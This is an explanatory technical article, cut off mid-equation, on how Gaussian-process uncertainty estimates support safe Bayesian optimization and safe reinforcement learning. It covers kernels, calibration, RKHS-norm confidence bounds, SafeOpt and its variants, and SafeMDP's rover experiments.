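# Gaussian-process uncertainty as a safety tool for exploration and distribution shift

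## What a Gaussian process knows about its own ignorance

A Gaussian process (GP) is a statistical model of an unknown function. Given a few measurements of the function, it predicts the value at any other input, with a standard deviation that estimates the likely size of the error. The method is older than machine learning. Geostatisticians call it kriging, and the textbook chapter *Gaussian Process Regression* cites Matheron's 1963 work for the term.

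GPs suit problems where data are scarce and hard to collect. Tuning a robot's controller is a typical case: an engineer has a few settings to adjust, each test takes time on the hardware, and there is no known formula for how performance depends on the settings. In Bayesian optimization, a program fits a GP to the results so far and uses it to choose the next test. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 110 papers that used Bayesian optimization for this kind of tuning on physical hardware, and named only one that replaced the GP with another kind of model.

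Safety researchers care mostly about the standard deviation. It is small near the measurements and usually grows farther away, so it seems to be a usable measure of how little data a system has to go on. Researchers have tried using it to limit a learning system to actions it can certify beforehand as safe, and to raise a warning when an input looks unlike the training data. How far it can be trusted for these purposes depends on how it is calculated.

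### From a kernel to an error bar

A GP is a probability distribution over functions. Whichever finite set of inputs one picks, the function's values there jointly follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution. A normal distribution needs only means and covariances, so a GP needs only a mean function, which most users set to zero, and a kernel, which fixes how strongly the values at two inputs vary together. The kernel therefore decides what counts as near. A very popular choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

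k(x, x′) = v · exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

Here v is the prior variance, the spread of the function's values before any data arrive, and ℓ is the lengthscale. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in the chapter *Regression* of their textbook on GPs, informally describe the lengthscale as roughly the distance one has to move before the function can change much. Function values at inputs one lengthscale apart have a correlation of 0.61, which falls to 0.14 at two lengthscales and 0.01 at three.

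Now some measurements come in. One could draw functions at random from the prior and throw out every one that misses the data; the survivors would make up the posterior, the GP after learning. Rasmussen and Williams offer this as a mental picture and then note that algebra gets there in one step. Write y for the list of measured values, τ for the standard deviation of the measurement noise, K for the matrix of kernel values between every pair of measured inputs, c(x) for the list of kernel values between a new input x and each measured input, and I for the identity matrix. Then:

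μ(x) = c(x)ᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − c(x)ᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ c(x)

The posterior mean μ(x) is the prediction. It is a weighted sum of the measurements. The posterior standard deviation σ(x) is the square root of the second quantity, which starts at the prior variance and loses whatever the data reveal about the function at x. (Solving these equations directly takes time that grows with the cube of the number of measurements, which hardly matters for fifty trials and matters a great deal for a million.)

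### One observation, by hand

A simple example has a squared-exponential kernel with lengthscale 1 and prior variance 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and one measurement, the value 1 at input 0. The matrix K is then the number 1, and K + τ² is 1.01. The two formulas simplify to μ(x) = c/1.01 and σ²(x) = 1 − c²/1.01, where c = exp(−x²/2).

| Input x | Kernel value c | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | Standard deviation of a fresh reading |
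|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At input 0, the prediction is slightly below the measured value of 1 because the allowance for noise pulls it toward the prior mean of 0. At 0.4, the prediction is almost the same, but its standard deviation is four times as large. At 3, the measurement has almost no effect, so the mean and standard deviation return to their prior values of 0 and 1.

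The measured value y appears in the formula for the mean but not in the formula for the variance. Once the kernel and noise level are fixed, σ(x) therefore depends only on where the measurements were taken. If the reading at input 0 had been 5, the prediction at 0.4 would jump to 4.57, but its standard deviation would stay at 0.40. This is a little unsettling, because under this prior a reading of 5 is almost five standard deviations from the mean and ought to cast doubt on the whole model. Surprising values can affect σ(x) only if the user refits the kernel's parameters to them.

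Those parameters strongly affect the standard deviation. With the same single measurement, the standard deviation at input 0.4 is 0.91 if the lengthscale is 0.3, and 0.17 if the lengthscale is 3.

### Two safety problems

When a system learns by trying things and a single bad trial can be harmful, it has to judge whether a setting is safe before trying it. In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015), Sui, Gotovos and colleagues required every value that their algorithm samples to exceed a safety threshold set in advance. Their examples include medical treatment that must keep a patient comfortable and robot controls that could damage the machine. A common approach, according to *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, is to place a GP prior on the unknown safety constraint and allow trials only where they are safe with high probability.

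In the one-observation example, suppose values below 0 are dangerous and the rule requires the mean minus two standard deviations to stay above 0. Input 0.4 passes by 0.12. Inputs out to about 0.46 also pass, and those beyond fail until a trial near the edge provides new data. A rule based on the mean alone would allow every input, because the mean never drops below 0.

In deployment, there are no trials to choose. The model has finished learning, and some of the inputs it receives are unlike anything in the training data, which statisticians call distribution shift. The model will produce a prediction for any input, so someone has to decide when to ignore the prediction and fall back on a human or a cautious default. With the same toy GP, a rule that rejects any input whose standard deviation exceeds 0.5 would reject everything more than about 0.53 from the single measurement.

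Both rules depend on uncertainty growing as inputs move away from the data, a property that neural network researchers call distance awareness. If σ stays small in a region that nobody has measured, the exploration rule classifies a dangerous trial there as safe and the deployment rule gives no warning.

### Ignorance and noise

If an experimenter measures input 0 a hundred times instead of once, the posterior standard deviation there falls from 0.10 to 0.01. The standard deviation of the next reading falls only from 0.14 to 0.10, because 0.10 is the instrument's noise, which more data can't remove. The repeats reduce epistemic uncertainty, the part that comes from lack of data. Stenger and colleagues use separate variances for the true performance of a setting, σ²(x), and for the next noisy observation of it, σ²(x) + τ². The repeats at input 0 barely help at input 0.4, where the standard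 deviation drops only from 0.40 to 0.38, so learning about 0.4 requires measuring closer to it.

Only the epistemic part of the uncertainty is useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs, because outcomes can be noisy even when the input is familiar. In exploration, the right safety margin depends on what could cause harm. It should reflect σ if safety is judged by a setting's average performance, and should also include the noise if one unlucky run can break the robot.

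Measurements don't show how much of their variation comes from the function and how much from noise, and the model's division between the two depends partly on the kernel. Rasmussen and Williams generated data from a GP with lengthscale 1 and noise of 0.1, then refitted the data with the wrong lengthscale and let the noise level adjust. With a lengthscale of 0.3, the estimated noise dropped to 0.00005 because the model treated differences between neighboring points as sharp wiggles in the function. With a lengthscale of 3, it rose to 0.89, and the model treated nearly all the structure in the data as noise. The standard remedy is to choose the parameters that maximize the marginal likelihood, the probability density that the model gives to the measurements as a whole. In this example, the marginal likelihood clearly favored the true values. But Stenger and colleagues warn that the fitted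 parameters can be poor when there are few observations, especially early in an optimization. This is a problem for safe exploration because the first certificates depend on the lengthscale.

### Right on average, or right everywhere

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 95 percent of its 95 percent intervals should contain the truth.

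Average coverage can hide failures in particular situations. A model's intervals could always contain the truth in nineteen out of twenty equally common kinds of situation and never in the twentieth, and its overall coverage would still be exactly 95 percent. *Multi-fidelity Gaussian process surrogate modeling for regression problems in physics* (2024) notes that a global correction is enough when the overall spread needs rescaling, but a local one is better when the variance is off only in certain places.

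Safe exploration requires more than good coverage, even local coverage. The shaded band in a typical GP plot, the mean plus or minus two standard deviations, is pointwise. Under the model, the function has about a 95 percent chance of lying inside the band at any single input. For a hundred inputs so far apart that their values are practically independent, the chance that the function lies inside the band at all of them is below 1 percent. An exploring system checks the band at every candidate setting, acts, updates the model and checks again, so it needs a confidence bound that contains the true function at all inputs at once and in every round. Such a bound has the form μ(x) ± βσ(x), and the theorems that supply β typically assume a known limit on the function's RKHS norm, which measures its complexity relative to the kernel.

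### When the kernel is wrong

A GP's intervals have the right coverage by construction if the true function is a draw from that GP, with the specified kernel and noise level. Calibration therefore depends on the kernel being right, which nobody can be sure of outside a simulation. The variance can be too low or too high. *Multi-fidelity Gaussian process surrogate modeling for regression problems in physics* notes that fitting by marginal likelihood often gives acceptable predictions with a variance that tends to be too low, while *Sharp Calibrated Gaussian Processes* (2023) describes posterior variances that are often "grossly conservative". An exploring system takes unsafe trials when its variance is too low and may never leave its starting point when it is too high.

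Graziani and Ngom (2025), in *Kernel Model Validation*, tested the effect of using the wrong kernel. They drew a rough function from a GP with a Matérn kernel, which lets the user set how smooth the functions are, and fitted noisy samples of it with the much smoother squared-exponential kernel. They then summed the squared errors at 80 held-out points, measured in units of the stated uncertainty and adjusted for correlations. For a correct model, the total should be around 80. With the squared-exponential kernel it was 129, and a total at least that high would have a probability of about 0.0004 if the model's uncertainties were right. The total was 85.8 with a Matérn kernel that was only slightly too smooth, and 80.7 with the true kernel.

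The badly wrong model's predictions were still fairly close to the held-out points, so a check on average prediction error could easily have passed it. Graziani and Ngom had encountered this problem with their own design algorithm, which circled its target for 136 rounds before settling. It needed 18 once it could add terms to its kernel whenever new data looked implausible. They caution that a single total can look acceptable when errors that are too large and errors that are too small cancel out, so they also inspect the whole distribution of scaled errors.

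Under distribution shift, such a test is of limited use, because a successful validation covers only inputs distributed like the held-out data. Where there are no data to hold out, the kernel alone determines σ, and the squared-exponential kernel is a bad choice there. In *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel* (another name for the squared-exponential), Karvonen and Oates (2026) prove that its posterior variance can fall close to zero far from every measurement. The kernel assumes functions so smooth that their values on any small patch determine them everywhere, so dense data in one corner reduce the variance across the whole domain. For noise-free data on an interval of length L, they show that n distinct measurements anywhere in the interval bring the variance at every point in it below 2(√2·L/ℓ)²ⁿ/n!.

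The earlier example had a lengthscale of 1 and a stretch from 0 to 3. After one measurement at 0, the standard deviation at input 3 was 1.00. By the bound, it would be under 0.001 after sixty exact measurements, all between 0 and 0.1. Real data are noisy. Karvonen and Oates prove that the variance still tends to zero in that case if the measurements keep filling in some small region, but they give no rate, so it may shrink much more slowly in practice. Refitting the lengthscale does not fix the problem, because the same lengthscale applies to the regions with and without data.

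They recommend defaulting to a low-order Matérn kernel. For Matérn kernels, they prove that the variance at a point cannot vanish unless measurements come arbitrarily close to it. They say the popular software packages GPy and scikit-learn violate this recommendation, and Stenger and colleagues, writing in the same year, still list the squared-exponential beside the Matérn as a reasonable starting point for tuning controllers. Even with a Matérn kernel, the theorem guarantees only that the standard deviation does not vanish away from the data. Its size there still depends on a lengthscale and a prior variance that someone had to choose or fit to measurements taken elsewhere.

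## Theorems that certify each trial before it is made

The coverage of a GP's intervals depends on the true function being a random draw from the prior. But a robot's performance is one fixed function of its controller settings, and it stays the same each time the experiment is repeated. If that function is improbable under the prior, the interval may miss it in nearly every repetition. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that only the measurement noise is random in this setting, so a guarantee has to hold for the fixed function.

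The confidence bound also has to hold at every candidate input and in every round, because an exploring system selects inputs that pass its safety test. A reading that is too high by chance near the edge of the safe region makes inputs just beyond the edge look safe, and the system often tries those next.

### If the prior is right

If the function really is a draw from the GP, a wider interval is enough to cover every input and round. A normal variable falls more than c standard deviations from its mean with probability at most exp(−c²/2). Srinivas, Krause and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, add up these probabilities over all N candidate inputs and all rounds, and choose the multiplier on the standard deviation so that the total stays below a failure probability δ. In round t, the multiplier is √(2 ln(N t² π² / 6δ)). For 100 candidates and δ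 = 0.05, it is 4.0 in the first round and 5.6 in the fiftieth.

Srinivas and colleagues needed such a bound for GP-UCB (upper confidence bound), an algorithm that always tries the input where μ(x) + βσ(x) is highest. This sum can be high because the prediction is high or the uncertainty is large, so the algorithm explores without a separate rule for exploring. They proved that for common kernels its average shortfall from the best possible value shrinks toward zero. GP-UCB doesn't limit how bad a single trial can be, but the confidence bounds in the safe algorithms come from this line of work.

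### Measuring complexity with the kernel

For a fixed function, some other assumption has to replace the random draw, since a function that can do anything between two measurements can also be dangerous there. The standard replacement is a limit on the function's RKHS norm. RKHS stands for reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the collection of functions that a given kernel can build. Center a copy of the kernel at each of several points zᵢ, multiply each copy by a weight aᵢ, and add them up:

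f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ k(x, zᵢ),  with ‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ)

The space consists of all such sums and their limits, and ‖f‖ is the norm. With the squared-exponential kernel of the earlier example (lengthscale 1, prior variance 1), a single bump of height 1 has norm 1. A function that falls from 1 to −1 over a distance of 3 has a norm of at least 1.42. If the same fall happens over a distance of 0.5, the norm is at least 4.13, or at least 12 with a lengthscale of 3. The norm therefore measures how hard a function is to build from a particular kernel, so a value like 4 is meaningful only when the kernel is specified.

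Functions drawn from a GP almost always have an infinite norm under that GP's own kernel, because they are too rough to belong to its RKHS. Srinivas and colleagues note that, as a result, their theorem for random functions and their theorem for fixed ones are separate results, and neither is a special case of the other.

### Counting what the data could reveal

The bounds also depend on information gain, which measures how much a set of noisy readings reduces uncertainty about the function. For a GP it is ½ ln det(I + K/τ²), where K is again the matrix of kernel values between the measured inputs and τ is the noise level. One reading with noise 0.1 gives 2.31 units. A second reading raises the total to only 2.65 if it is at the same input, but to 4.62 if it is far away.

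The maximum information gain γ is the most information that any choice of t inputs could yield. Finding the best choice exactly is computationally hard, but always measuring where σ is largest yields at least 63 percent of the maximum, so dividing the information gained this way by 0.63 gives an upper limit on γ. How fast γ grows with t depends on the kernel. For functions of one variable, Srinivas and colleagues show that it grows no faster than the square of ln t with the squared-exponential kernel. For a Matérn kernel with smoothness 5/2, their limit is roughly t to the power 2/7, because rougher functions leave more to learn.

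### The bound

Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, proved the version that most analyses of safe exploration now use. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every input x and every round t at once,

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β σ(x),  where β = B + R √(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

Here f is the true function, and μ and σ are the GP's posterior mean and standard deviation given the measurements made before round t. B is an upper bound on the RKHS norm of f. The noise must be R-sub-Gaussian, which means its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. γ is the maximum information gain from t − 1 measurements, and δ is the probability of failure that the user will accept.

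The sum in β reflects two sources of error. Even with noise-free readings, the GP's prediction would differ from the true function between measurements, by at most Bσ(x). Noise in the readings also shifts the prediction, by at most σ(x) times a measure of the accumulated noise. The rest of the proof shows that the accumulated noise stays small in every round.

Chowdhury and Gopalan bound the accumulated noise by constructing a quantity that behaves like a gambler's fortune in a game with no edge. It starts at 1, never goes below zero, and never rises on average from one round to the next. Large accumulated noise would make this quantity large, but it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the game lasts. This gives a bound for all rounds together. The bound holds even when the algorithm chooses each input after seeing the earlier readings, just as a gambler may choose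 each bet after seeing the earlier results. The information gain appears in the bound because the proof averages the quantity over functions drawn from a GP. This GP is used only in the proof, and the true function need not resemble a draw from it.

### From 2009 to a number one can compute

Srinivas and colleagues had already proved a bound for fixed functions, with the multiplier √(2B² + 300 γ ln³(t/δ)), assuming the noise never exceeds a known limit. The factor of 300 makes the bound nearly useless as a safety margin. In the one-observation example (the value 1 measured at input 0, with noise 0.1), B = 1 and δ = 0.05 give a multiplier of at least about 200. The prediction at input 0 is only 9.95 standard deviations above zero, so the bound couldn't certify even the input where 1 was measured. *Streaming kernel regression with provably adaptive mean, variance, and regularization* (2017)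 calls the 2009 bounds for this setting "quite loose".

Chowdhury and Gopalan removed the large constant and the cubed logarithm, but their theorem fixes the noise variance in the GP's formulas at slightly above 1, whatever the real noise is. In the example, this lowers the prediction at input 0 from 0.99 to about 0.5 and raises its standard deviation from 0.10 to 0.71. The multiplier is only 1.29, but the lower bound is still about −0.4, so this version also certifies nothing after one reading.

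A third problem is γ itself. Published growth rates say how γ behaves eventually, with unspecified constants, whereas a controller needs an actual number today. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, replaced the most that the data could have revealed with what the data in hand did reveal. Three years later, Fiedler and colleagues found that results in Abbasi-Yadkori's 2013 doctoral thesis, *Online learning for linearly parametrized control problems*, already implied a bound that is equally good or slightly better. Few machine learning researchers had used it. With τ² for the noise variance in the GP's formulas, it reads:

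β = B + (R/τ) √(ln det(I + K/τ²) + 2 ln(1/δ))

Everything under the square root comes from the inputs already measured and the chosen δ. But nobody knows β before collecting the data, so the formula can't predict how many trials a task will take. It can still certify the next trial, which is what safety requires.

In the example, with R = τ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this gives β = B + 3.26. Fiedler and colleagues tested their 2021 bound on simulated functions that met all its assumptions, with 50 noisy readings of each. The average multiplier was between 4.2 and 5.0 for failure probabilities from 0.1 down to 0.0001, and the interval contained the whole function every time. These multipliers are close to the ones engineers had been picking by hand.

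*Generalized Kernelized Bandits* (2025) derives a new bound that weights each sample by its noise variance, for problems where some inputs give much noisier readings than others.

### SafeOpt, step by step

SafeOpt, the algorithm that Sui, Gotovos and colleagues introduced in 2015, uses such a bound to choose trials. The user supplies a list of candidate inputs, a safety threshold h, at least one input already known to be safe, and a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how steeply the true function can rise or fall. In the simplest case, the function to maximize also defines safety.

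In each round, SafeOpt takes the GP's interval μ(x) ± βσ(x) at every candidate x and intersects it with the intervals for x from earlier rounds, so the interval never widens. The ends of the resulting interval are the lower and upper bounds.

SafeOpt then computes the safe set. It takes the lower bound at each input it has already certified and subtracts L times the distance to a new input. If the result is at or above h, the new input is safe too, because the function can't fall fast enough to cross the threshold over that distance.

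A safe input is a potential maximizer, meaning it could be the best one, if its upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound in the safe set. Any other safe input is certainly worse than one already found. A safe input may also be worth trying because it could enlarge the safe set. In SafeOpt, it is a potential expander if a true value equal to its upper bound would certify at least one new input as safe.

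SafeOpt then tries whichever potential maximizer or expander has the widest interval, adds the reading to the GP, and repeats until the widest interval is narrower than a chosen accuracy. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) describes the same loop for problems where an input must satisfy several safety constraints. This version returns the safe input with the highest lower bound on the reward.

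### What the guarantee covers

If the assumptions hold and β comes from a valid formula, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every input SafeOpt tries has a true value of at least h, and after finitely many trials it finds an input whose value is within the user's chosen accuracy ε of the best in the reachable set.

The reachable set contains everything that the algorithm could certify if it knew the function to within ε wherever it was allowed to measure. Start with the initial safe inputs. Add each input x that has a neighbor x′ already in the set with

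f(x′) − ε − L · distance(x, x′) ≥ h

and repeat until nothing more qualifies. A hill on the far side of a dangerous valley never qualifies, even if its peak is the best point of all. Nor does a region connected to the start only by a narrow ridge just above the threshold. If the candidates are 0.1 apart, L is 1 and ε is 0.05, the function has to exceed the threshold by at least 0.15 at some point in the set before that point's neighbor can join. The phrase "safely reachable optimum" in papers on SafeOpt means the best input within this set, and a different starting point can give a different answer.

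The failure probability δ applies to the whole run. With δ = 0.05, at most one run in twenty contains an unsafe trial, but the theorem doesn't limit how many unsafe trials such a run contains or how bad they are.

The promise to finish exploring is much weaker in practice than the promise of safety. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018), in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, bound the number of trials that a closely related algorithm needs to certify the reachable set. For one safety constraint, it is the smallest t for which

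t / (β² γ) ≥ C (N + 1) / ε²

where N is the number of reachable inputs and C = 8 / ln(1 + 1/τ²). Take noise of 0.1, a hundred reachable inputs and an accuracy of 0.1, and hold β at 4 and γ at 10, which is generous because both grow with t. The formula then asks for about 2.8 million trials. Someone who can afford fifty runs on a robot gets a real safety guarantee from the theorem, and no useful information about how far those fifty runs will get.

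### Two stages, or no Lipschitz constant

SafeOpt uses one rule, picking the most uncertain input, both to expand the safe set and to optimize within it. In 2018, Sui and colleagues separated the two tasks in StageOpt, which first samples only expanders and then runs GP-UCB inside the safe set. The split helps when safety and usefulness are different measurements on different scales, because comparing the widths of their confidence intervals then makes little sense. In a clinical trial, for example, researchers could use the first stage to ask patients only whether a treatment is comfortable. In the second stage, GP-UCB also favors promising inputs, whereas SafeOpt would keep choosing the most uncertain one. However, the first stage may use up trials mapping safe regions that turn out to be useless.

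*Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) also uses a two-phase design. The first phase runs a fixed number of random trials in a starting set, and the second applies the upper-confidence rule within the inputs it can certify. This design is simpler, but the random trials are not concentrated near the boundary of the safe set, where a reading would expand the set most.

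Users have also wanted to change SafeOpt's reliance on the Lipschitz constant L, because few engineers know how steep an unknown function is. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause adapted SafeOpt to tuning flight controllers in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015). *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* (2023) describes Berkenkamp's modified version, which doesn't use the constant. In this version, an input is safe if its own lower bound, μ(x) − βσ(x), meets the threshold. To find expanders, the algorithm adds an artificial reading at an input's upper bound to a copy of the GP and checks whether any new input would then pass. Safety still follows directly from the confidence bound, but the theorem about finishing exploration doesn't carry over automatically, because its reachable set depends on L.

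Dropping L can expand or shrink the set of inputs the algorithm certifies, depending on the value of L. In the one-observation example with β = 4, the lower bound at input 0 is 0.59, so the original rule certifies inputs out to 0.59/L. This distance is 0.59 if L is 1 and 0.12 if a cautious user enters 5. The modified rule certifies inputs out to 0.22 in both cases. Tokmak and colleagues don't need a separate L because they use the function's RKHS norm to bound the difference between its values at x and x′ by ‖f‖ √(2(k(x, x) − k(x, x′))). For the kernel in the example, this means a function with norm 1 can't have a slope above 1.

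In 2024, Fiedler and colleagues took the opposite approach with LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization), which keeps the Lipschitz constant L for safety and drops the bound on the RKHS norm. An error in the GP can therefore lead to poor trials but not unsafe ones. The safety guarantee is then only as reliable as the user's value of L.

### The price of a larger multiplier

The one-observation example shows what caution costs. The threshold is 0, and the modified rule without a Lipschitz constant decides which inputs are safe.

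| Multiplier β | How one might arrive at it | Inputs certified out to |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Two standard deviations, by convention | 0.46 |
| 4 | Four standard deviations | 0.22 |
| 4.26 | Computable bound, B = 1, δ = 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 5.26 | Computable bound, B = 2, δ = 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 9.95 or more | Computable bound, B above about 6.7 | Nothing, not even input 0 |

To certify more inputs, the system has to measure farther out. With β = 2, the widest interval in the safe set is at the edge, so the algorithm measures there. Suppose the true function is exp(−x²/2), which has norm 1 and never goes below zero, and the readings are accurate to two decimals. A trial at 0.46 returns 0.90 and extends the certified region to 0.94. With β = 4, a trial at 0.22 returns 0.98 and extends the region to 0.49. Two trials with β = 4 certify about as much of the input range as one with β = 2.

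Every input in this example is safe, so the extra caution gained nothing, but the algorithm cannot determine this in advance. Another function with the same reading at input 0 might drop below zero at 0.4, and β = 2 would allow a trial there. The multiplier has to allow for the worst function within the norm limit, so a user who is unsure of B and sets it high will need more trials. If B is set high enough, the algorithm never leaves its starting point, and the guarantee holds trivially.

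### What the proof needs

Each assumption does specific work in the proof:

- **A known limit on the norm.** The part of the error that doesn't come from noise is at most ‖f‖σ(x). If the true norm is 3 and the user enters 1, the interval can be too narrow by up to 2σ(x).

- **The right kernel, fixed in advance.** The true function has to lie in the RKHS of the kernel that the GP uses, or it has no finite norm for B to limit. Refitting the lengthscale during the run breaks the argument in another way, because the new kernel depends on noise that has already occurred, as if the gambler could change old bets after seeing the results.

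- **Noise that averages to zero and has light tails.** If a sensor always reads 0.2 too high, its errors add up where the proof needs them to cancel. With heavy tails, the average of the gambler's fortune can become infinite, and its odds of growing large no longer have a limit.

- **Inputs chosen only from earlier results.** An engineer who deletes failed runs from the data after seeing them has selected the noise, which is then no longer zero on average.

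- **A function that stays the same.** If a motor wears out halfway through, the early readings describe a different function, and the GP counts the difference as noise.

- **A direct reading of safety.** Each trial has to return a noisy value of the quantity that defines safety. The theorem can't protect against a hazard that nobody measures, and it certifies the underlying value f(x), not every noisy outcome around it.

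- **A safe place to start.** With a prior mean of 0 and a threshold of 0, the lower bound before any data is −β everywhere. Nothing passes.

- **A valid Lipschitz constant, in the original SafeOpt.** If the function is steeper than L allows, it can cross the threshold between a certified input and its neighbor.

Researchers have relaxed some of these assumptions. Tokmak and colleagues handle heavy-tailed noise, such as that from network delays or radar, if the user can draw samples from the noise distribution. They draw many samples in each round and use the largest as a limit on that round's noise. This makes the interval wider, because the noise part of their multiplier can grow with the square root of the number of trials. With light-tailed noise and a squared-exponential kernel, it grows only with a power of the logarithm of that number.

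If the lengthscale of a squared-exponential kernel is too short, the function stays in the RKHS but its norm can increase. For example, a bump with lengthscale 1 has norm 1 under its own kernel and about 1.23, measured over the whole line, under a kernel with lengthscale 0.5. The user therefore has to raise B as well, by a factor of up to √2 in this case. Fiedler and colleagues argued in 2021 that a lengthscale that is too short does no harm, because it allows more complex functions, and that the bound holds unchanged, but this does not account for the increase in norm. A lengthscale that is too long is worse, because the function may then lie outside the RKHS. The 2021 paper also gives a bound for kernels that are wrong by a known amount, which widens the interval further and adds a margin that depends on the readings.

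The limit on the norm, B, is the hardest to supply. Srinivas and colleagues remark that when B is unknown, an optimizer can guess a value and double it as needed. That works when a bad guess only reduces performance, but in safe exploration the first sign that the guess was too low may be an unsafe trial that B should have prevented. Fiedler and colleagues say that deriving such a limit from reasonable prior knowledge is very difficult in practice. They wrote in 2024 that, to the best of their knowledge, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had replaced the theorem's multiplier with a rule of thumb and so had lost the guarantee.

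## Safe reinforcement learning with Gaussian-process models of dynamics

SafeOpt starts every trial from the same place. An engineer runs one controller setting, records the result and puts the robot back where it was. No one can do this for a rover exploring Mars, so where each move takes it determines which moves are possible next. The floor of a crater may be flat and safe to stand on, but a rover that drives in will be stuck if the walls are too steep to climb.

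In reinforcement learning (RL), a system learns by taking one action after another. The system's state is everything about its situation that affects what happens next, such as a rover's position or a pendulum's angle and speed. The dynamics are the rule that turns a state and an action into the next state, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Checking that each action is safe on its own is not enough, because an action that does no immediate harm can lead to a state where every further action is dangerous.

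### Safe places with no way out

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) started with an easy version of the problem in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical model of states, actions and transitions. Their MDP has finitely many states, and the algorithm is given the exact state each action leads to. It is not given which states are safe, so it models a safety value at each state with a GP.

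Their algorithm, SafeMDP, lets the rover visit a new state only if it meets three conditions:

- **Safety.** The new state passes the same Lipschitz test that SafeOpt uses to certify inputs.
- **Reachability.** A single action leads there from a certified state.
- **Returnability.** Some path leads from the new state back to the certified set, and every state on the path passes the safety test.

SafeMDP checks returnability by working backward from the certified set. It adds every safe state from which one action leads into the set, and repeats this until there are no more states to add. Suppose square A is certified and squares B, C and D all pass the safety test. From A the rover can drive to B or D. B leads only to C, C leads back to A, and no action leads out of D. The backward search adds C, then B, but never D. The rover may therefore drive to B, from which it can return to A through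 C, but not to D.

SafeMDP uses potential expanders, as SafeOpt does. It picks the expander with the widest confidence interval and sends the rover there by the shortest safe path. Under much the same assumptions as SafeOpt's theorem, Turchetta and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the rover never enters an unsafe state or gets stuck, and that after finitely many readings SafeMDP has certified as safe every state the rover could safely reach.

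Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a digital terrain model of a 120-by-70-meter patch of Mars, divided into one-meter squares. One corner has a hill that the rover can't climb, and another has a crater that it can't leave. The rover can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but they set the limit at 25, which allows a rise of 0.47 meters per square. Their GP models the terrain's height with a Matérn kernel, a lengthscale of 14.5 meters and a prior standard deviation of 10 meters. Under this prior, the height difference between neighboring squares has a standard deviation of about 0.89 meters, so no step outside the starting set counts as safe before the rover collects data.

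Each method ran for 525 rounds or until its first unsafe action. SafeMDP explored over 80 percent of the safely reachable area and stayed out of the crater. Without the returnability condition, the rover soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target. Without the safety condition, it drove over the crater's rim and attempted an unsafe action, as did a rover that moved at random. A version that ignored whether a reading could enlarge the certified set was safe but covered only a small part of the area.

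The comparison shows that the rover needed both safety and returnability, but it provides little evidence about the theorem's failure probability, because Turchetta and colleagues tested on one patch of terrain, tuned the kernel's parameters for it, and replaced the theorem's multiplier with a constant. The interval, as they write it, extends only 1.41 standard deviations on each side, and a normal variable falls below such an interval about 8 percent of the time.

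### When the wheels slip

SafeMDP assumes that the rover always reaches the intended state. The algorithm in *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) also models an unknown safety function with a GP, but it allows each action to lead to one of several states with known probabilities, as when a rover skids on sand.

Whether the rover returns to the certified set now depends on chance. The algorithm first finds safe states with an action that has some chance of entering the certified set and no chance of leaving the safe states. It then discards any state from which a slip could lead to a state without such an action, and repeats this until the set stops shrinking. From every remaining state, the rover can keep trying and will eventually return with probability 1. Reaching a state requires a similar test. If a rover aiming for one square sometimes skids into the next,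 both squares must pass, however small the chance of a skid.

These tests work on a finite list of states. In continuous spaces, keeping track of safe sets takes a lot of computation, so Shinde and colleagues drop the return test and check only that the rover's current and next states are safe. They say this gives up the guarantee of completing the task but keeps the robot safe at each moment. If a robot can stop and wait, the worst result may be getting stranded. But a drone or a moving car can't always stop, so it could reach a state that is safe but leaves it no safe next action. The continuous version also assumes that slips are normally distributed, which gives every outcome some probability, so it could never meet a strict requirement of zero risk.

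The GP's kernel must also be chosen carefully. Shinde and colleagues mainly use the squared-exponential kernel, which Karvonen and Oates warn can give low uncertainty estimates far from any data. When the safe set comes directly from the GP's bounds, as in the continuous version, Shinde and colleagues advise choosing the kernel's parameters so that distant unexplored states count as unsafe.

### A region the system cannot leave

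A rover's programmer may know where each action leads, but the dynamics of a pendulum or a drone are partly unknown. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017), Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues write the next state as h(x, u) + g(x, u), where x is the current state and u the action. The known part h comes from a physical model, and a GP learns that model's error g from observed transitions.

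Safety here means being able to return to a goal state, such as a pendulum standing upright. Control engineers prove this with a Lyapunov function v, which is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, like height above the bottom of a bowl. The states where v is at most some value c form a region containing the goal. If v falls at every step from every state in that region except the goal, the system can't leave the region and eventually settles at the goal. For mechanical systems, energy is often a good candidate for v.

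With unknown dynamics, v has to fall for every next state that the confidence bound allows:

v(μ(x, u)) + Λ β σ(x, u) < v(x)

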